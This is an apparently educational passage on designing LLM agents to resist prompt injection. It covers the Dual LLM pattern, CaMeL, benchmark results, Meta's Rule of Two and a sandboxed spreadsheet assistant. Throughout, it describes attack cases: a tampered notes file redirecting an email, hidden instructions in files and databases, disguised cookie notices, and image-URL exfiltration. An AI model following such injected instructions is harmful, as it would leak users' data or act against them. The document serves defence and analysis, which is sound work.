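Static checks, classifiers and people all judge an action after a model has chosen it, possibly under an attacker's influence. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping the attacker's text away from the model that chooses actions. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

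Suppose Joe writes, "Email my accountant the total of my deposits. Her address is in notes.txt." The privileged model plans the steps, and the quarantined model finds the address. If the notes also contain an instruction to delete Joe's files, it has no effect, because the quarantined model can't delete files and the privileged model never reads the instruction.

But an attacker who can edit the notes could replace the accountant's address with their own. The plan would stay the same, and Joe's total would go to the attacker.

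CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this flaw. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For Joe's request, it might look like this:

```python
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's email address", notes)
total = add_deposits("deposits.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, body=total)
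```

Willison explains how CaMeL runs such a program:

1. A custom interpreter uses Python's `ast` module to parse the program into a tree, then evaluates the tree node by node, much as the calculator does.
2. It attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. A new value inherits the tags of the values it came from. Since `notes` is untrusted, `address` is too.
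4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, for example that emails may go only to trusted addresses.
5. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

Joe would therefore get a question about the attacker's address before the email was sent. He would also get one about his accountant's real address if it wasn't on his trusted list, because both addresses came from the same file.

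### CaMeL's results and their cost

The usual test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel applications, with attacks hidden in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as showing that CaMeL nearly eliminated attacks while keeping task performance comparable.

Later reruns confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but that version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own rival system, completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the checks off.

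Some of CaMeL's security may come from doing too little, as with the weak agents in CIBER. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but didn't finish the user's task. In 84% of them, CaMeL made at most two tool calls and then ended with an ordinary message. An agent that stops after reading a bill avoids paying an attacker because it makes no payment at all. All of these cases used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and a model that writes better plans might finish more tasks.

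*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Each agent had its own CaMeL but no security policies, so the only protection was that untrusted text couldn't change an agent's plan. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In a separate test on industrial tasks, the share completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

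These averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, this test therefore shows CaMeL's drawbacks but no benefit. CaMeL could help GPT-5.5 only against stronger attacks, which Peters-Gill and colleagues note have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

### What CaMeL can't stop

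The interpreter protects a plan only if the plan is sensible. One banking task in AgentDojo is to read a file and follow its instructions. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. Anyone who could edit the file could therefore control the tools.

Policies can block such a program, but they can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. Garby and colleagues built their own system, with machine-checked proofs about how it tracks data. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task where the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and the attacker has changed the file.

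Untrusted data can also affect which branch of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click through websites. Such an agent's plan might include a step to close any cookie notice. An attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it and opens the attacker's website, even though the attacker added no step to the plan.

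Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then sets it to false if Joe's balance is low. If his balance is high, the program skips the second assignment, so the interpreter doesn't mark `rich` as derived from the balance, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. This makes CaMeL's guarantee weaker than it seems, but an attacker can't easily exploit the gap, because the privileged model would have to write such a program and it never reads the attacker's text.

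CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstrations, the main agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, had it summarised and put the summary in a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database reached the messaging agent's privileged model, which added an email to an outsider. The team fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, and no attack in their benchmark then succeeded.

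Keeping the privileged model away from data also makes ordinary work harder. In the code interpreter session, the model opened Joe's spreadsheet and found the deposits in a column called "Paid in". CaMeL's privileged model couldn't have done this. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output so the models could plan without seeing the output itself.

Finally, somebody has to write and maintain the policies. If they are too strict, frequent approval prompts bring back the fatigue that Anthropic measured.

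### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that a developer can apply without a special interpreter. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

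An agent that reads spam, has access to the inbox and can send email could forward private messages to an attacker. The developer can remove one of these abilities by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, giving it a test inbox, or limiting who it can write to. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends supervision, such as human approval.

Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Evoke sells security products, but Anthropic's study supports the objection, at least when users are asked for approval often. Meta itself warns that users may confirm blindly.

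Meta's diagram also labels any combination of two of the properties "Safe", as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes. This label is too strong, because an agent without private data can still follow injected instructions to send spam or publish malware, and one that reads only trusted files can still delete a database by mistake. In the text, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and lists agent mistakes among the risks it doesn't cover. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where no outsider injected anything.

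### OWASP and government guidance

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of software security risks, has published a list of the top ten risks for AI agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it. The table matches five of the risks with the mechanisms that address them.

| OWASP risk | Relevant mechanism | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | A planner that never reads untrusted text | Data can still steer the plan's branches |
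| Tool misuse | Small grammars and policies on tool calls | Somebody has to write the policies |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Narrow permissions and a key broker | Code can misuse the access it has |
| Unexpected code execution | Static checks, review and a sandbox | Harmful code that stays within its limits |
| Exploiting people's trust | Rare prompts written by the host application | People still approve bad requests |

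A system that handles important files needs both isolation and code review, because reviewers miss attacks and isolation doesn't protect the data a program is allowed to change. TechRepublic's summary of unexpected code execution describes unsafe code that runs "without proper isolation or review", which a developer could take to mean that either is enough.

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* adds that attackers can use fake explanations to get people to approve unsafe actions. This is another reason not to let the model write its own approval prompts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login doesn't establish what an agent is authorised to do. The online job marketplace had this problem because its database accepted any query from the website's account.

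OWASP's guidance and governments' guidance aren't fully independent, so agreement between them shouldn't count as two separate endorsements. In *Agentic Security*, slides hosted by the US standards agency NIST, Sotiropoulos (2026) says he co-leads OWASP's agent list and wrote material on implementing the UK government's AI cybersecurity code. Neither list of risks replaces testing whether a particular safeguard works.

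### A design for a mathematics assistant

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies restrictions like these to ten kinds of application. Such restrictions suit a mathematics assistant that reads users' files, because it needs untrusted inputs and private data but can usually work without external communication.

Simple sums can go to the calculator, and problems without a file can go to Python in an empty sandbox. Suppose Joe uploads his spreadsheet and asks how much he deposited in 2025. The assistant could handle this as follows:

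1. The host application copies that one file into a new sandbox with no network access, not even name lookups. The sandbox contains no access keys and has limits on time and memory.
2. A quarantined model reads the headings and the first few rows. It has to say which columns contain the dates and the deposits, and the host application accepts only column numbers.
3. The privileged model receives Joe's question and those numbers, but no text from the file. It writes a program to add up the right rows.
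4. A static check rejects the program if it uses anything outside a short list of table and arithmetic functions, or tries to save over the input file.
5. The sandbox runs the program. If it fails, the privileged model gets the type of error and the line number. It doesn't get the full message, because Python's error messages can quote the contents of a cell.
6. The host application shows Joe the total, the headings of the columns it came from and the number of rows counted.

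Suppose a cell contains an instruction to send the file to a stranger. The quarantined model may read the instruction, but it can return only column numbers. The privileged model never reads the instruction, the program has no function for sending anything, and the sandbox has no network access. The attacker could still get the quarantined model to choose the wrong column, so Joe should see the headings.

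The host application should also display charts from the sandbox in the chat window but block images from elsewhere. If the window automatically loads images from web addresses in an answer, an address could contain Joe's data, and loading the image would send that data to whoever runs the server.

If Joe wants the total in euros, the assistant needs exchange rates. Sending Wolfram|Alpha one query for each deposit would reveal their dates. The host application can instead download a full year of rates, cut off the network, and then open the spreadsheet. Meta allows a similar one-way switch, in which an agent loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to private data.

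Joe needs an approval prompt only if he asks the assistant to replace his original file or send the result to somebody. Otherwise, the assistant saves its work as a new file.

Some spreadsheets won't fit this design, such as one with several tables on a page or with deposits described in sentences. For these, the developer could let a single model read the file and write ordinary Python that runs in the same closed sandbox. Injected text could then change the program and corrupt the answer, so the host application should label the answer as less reliable and show the code. The program still couldn't send the file out or alter Joe's original.
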